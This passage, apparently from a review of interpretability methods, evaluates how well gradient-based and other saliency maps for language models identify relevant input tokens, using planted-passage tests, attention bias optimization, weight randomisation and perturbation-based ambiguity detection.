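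### A known passage in irrelevant text

Planting a passage in a long text gives a known right answer to check saliency against, which deletion tests lack. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated prose and asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they calculated the hit ratio, the share of total saliency on the system prompt, the planted sentence and the question. The unrelated prose should get almost no saliency.

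They tested seven existing methods, including gradient norm, gradient × input, and methods based on attention or on removing tokens. All seven put most of their saliency on irrelevant text, and the share grew as prompts got longer. The table compares gradient × input with an even spread over all tokens, with AT2, and with attention bias optimization, the researchers' own method. AT2 learns how to weight attention heads and was usually the best of the existing methods.

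| Model and prompt length | Even spread | Gradient × input | AT2 | Attention bias optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 1,000 tokens | 7.5% | 12.2% | 21.2% | 41.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B, 4,000 tokens | 1.9% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | 7.2% | 13.6% | 20.4% | 45.3% |
| Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens | 0.7% | 1.8% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, 1,000 tokens | 8.2% | 10.3% | 21.8% | 38.9% |
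| DeepSeek-R1 14B, 10,000 tokens | 0.8% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 15.4% |

Some of the decline that Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse in accuracy comes from the way the hit ratio is calculated. The relevant text stays at about 75 tokens while the irrelevant text grows, so the hit ratio will fall even for a method that separates the two equally well at every length. Dividing the hit ratio by the value an even spread of scores would give makes the comparison fairer. By this measure, gradient × input got worse for LLaMA2-7B, falling from 1.6 to 0.9 times an even spread, but improved from 1.9 to 2.5 times for Mistral-7B and from 1.3 to 1.8 times for the DeepSeek model. AT2 and attention bias optimization improved in all three models. The clearest result is that gradient × input barely favours the relevant text at any length.

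A ranking can also be useful despite a low hit ratio. If each of 75 relevant tokens scored ten times as much as each of 3,925 irrelevant ones, the ranking would be perfect but the hit ratio would be only 16%. In another experiment, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 79% of questions correctly when the tokens were scored by gradient × input, compared with 46% for a baseline that scored all tokens equally. With 90% removed, the figures were 41% and 4%. This fits Huang and Chan's finding that the scores work best when more than half the text remains. They seem better at identifying words a model doesn't need than at identifying the few that matter most.

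The planted-passage test covers only retrieval, where the answer sits in one place, so it provides little information about prompts that require reasoning or whose evidence is spread out. It also counts the whole system prompt as relevant, so a method that assigns high saliency to the first token just because of its position would get credit for it. The assumption that irrelevant text has no effect is slightly too strict, because every extra token competes for attention.

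#### Attention bias optimization

The proposed alternative came from an experiment with contradictory passwords. When the text contained three passwords, the model usually gave the first. Adding a positive number to the second message's attention scores before the softmax raised the probability of the second password from about 14% to 40%, and the model switched its answer.

Attention bias optimization turns this into a saliency method. It gives each token $i$ a bias $\alpha_i$, adds it to the token's attention score in every head and layer, and searches for the biases that minimise

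$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $y$ is the target token and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first term rewards biases that make the answer likelier, and the second penalises raising many biases at once. The final biases are the saliency scores.

It clearly beat the other methods on the planted-passage test, although it still put 81% of its saliency on irrelevant text for LLaMA2-7B at 4,000 tokens. Unlike a contribution score, a token's bias is high if paying more attention to the token would help the answer, whether or not the model relied on it in the original run. The bias and the contribution score coincide for a planted password, but they might differ for a misleading remark that the model mostly ignored. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that optimising separately for each prompt adds compute and that results vary between runs. Because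 all the layers share one bias per token, the method can't produce a layer-by-layer map.

### Randomising the weights

Another test changes the model instead of the prompt. Researchers compute a saliency map, replace some or all of the model's weights with random numbers, recompute the map and measure the correlation between the two maps. If the map hardly changes, it reflects only the text or the architecture, not anything the model learned.

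Applying this to layer-by-layer gradient × activation takes some care. The score can be written as

$$g \cdot h = \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. If we randomise only the layers above layer $l$, the states at layer $l$ stay exactly as they were. A state of length 1,000 will then usually have a much larger absolute score than one of length 10, even if both gradients point in random directions. Two maps of absolute scores could look alike for this reason while the signed scores had become meaningless, so it is worth comparing both. It also makes sense to leave out the blank cells in the last two rows, which are zero whatever the weights are.

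The weight-randomisation test can detect a saliency map that doesn't depend on the model, but passing it is weak evidence that the map ranks words correctly. Almost any formula that uses the weights will give a different map when they change, including formulas that rank words badly. The randomised model also has no sensible answer to explain, so there is no correct map to compare with.

Repeating the analysis on a randomised model might be more useful for pairs of prompts. If the difference between the clean and perturbed maps looks the same in that model, it probably comes from something like a typo splitting a word into more tokens.

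### The case for using gradient scores anyway

Gradient scores are best defended as a low-compute way to choose which tokens to test. One backward pass ranks every token, and the ranking is often better than chance. Intervening on the top-ranked tokens can then show whether they drive the output. If the scores are used this way, a weak ranking wastes some tests but doesn't lead to false conclusions.

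Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, use gradients in this way to detect ambiguous questions. A question like "When did the team win the championship?" has no single answer unless we know which team and which championship. Their idea is that small changes of wording should upset a model's answers to ambiguous questions more than its answers to clear ones. One version of the detector works as follows:

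1. Find the token that the model would write first in its answer, and compute the gradient norm of its log-probability at each input embedding.
2. Select the three highest-scoring words and replace them with synonyms.
3. Collect the model's answers to the original and altered questions, and measure how much they disagree.

The gradient norm suits this purpose because it measures sensitivity.

The researchers measured performance by the probability that an ambiguous question scores higher than a clear one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Over four datasets, the detectors that use the model's internals averaged 0.61 to 0.63 across three model families. This is a modest but consistent gain over the best methods that only sampled answers or asked the model directly, which averaged 0.57 to 0.59.

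This is weak support for gradients, though. Choosing the words with learned masks or the logit lens gave scores within about 0.02 of the gradient's. Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal is "mainly carried by the perturbation". A version that ignores the model's internals and applies fixed rewording rules did better on average in two of the three families, scoring 0.62 to 0.64. The main results don't include a comparison with synonyms for randomly chosen words, which would test the gradient's value.

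Earlier evidence on this point is mixed. Marjanović and colleagues found that changing gradient-chosen words did more damage than changing random ones only when very few words were changed. *How Perturbations Propagate* compares random and gradient-chosen replacement tokens in the same positions, so it tests the choice of replacement, not the choice of which word to replace.

The defence also depends on researchers carrying out the interventions. Without them, the map provides only a ranking, which was no better than chance in several of the settings above.

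### Do these results apply to inner layers?

Deletion, synonym swaps and planted passages change the text, so they test the scores of input words. To test the score of a hidden state at an inner layer, researchers have to overwrite that state.

Jantsch and colleagues ranked attention heads and feed-forward neurons by several methods, then removed or kept the top-ranked ones. Gradients did far better here than at the input. Attribution patching, which uses gradients, scored between 32 and 231 across six models and two tasks, compared with 2 to 9 for random rankings. (Scores can exceed 100 because a model with only some of its components sometimes gives the right answer a higher probability than the full model does.) On GPT-2 Large, attribution patching beat target propagation, although gradient × input had done no better than random on the same model's input tokens.

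However, the residual-stream states in a layer-by-layer map are a harder case than heads and neurons, because normalisation can keep the gradient from reflecting their effect. The same problem probably weakens gradient × input at the embeddings, so the failures seen at the input may well occur for these states too.

Hou and Castanon's more encouraging results at inner layers came from RoBERTa, which doesn't have this problem. A comparable test on a current decoder-only model would zero the top-scored states at each layer, zero the same number of random states at that layer, and compare the effects on the target score.
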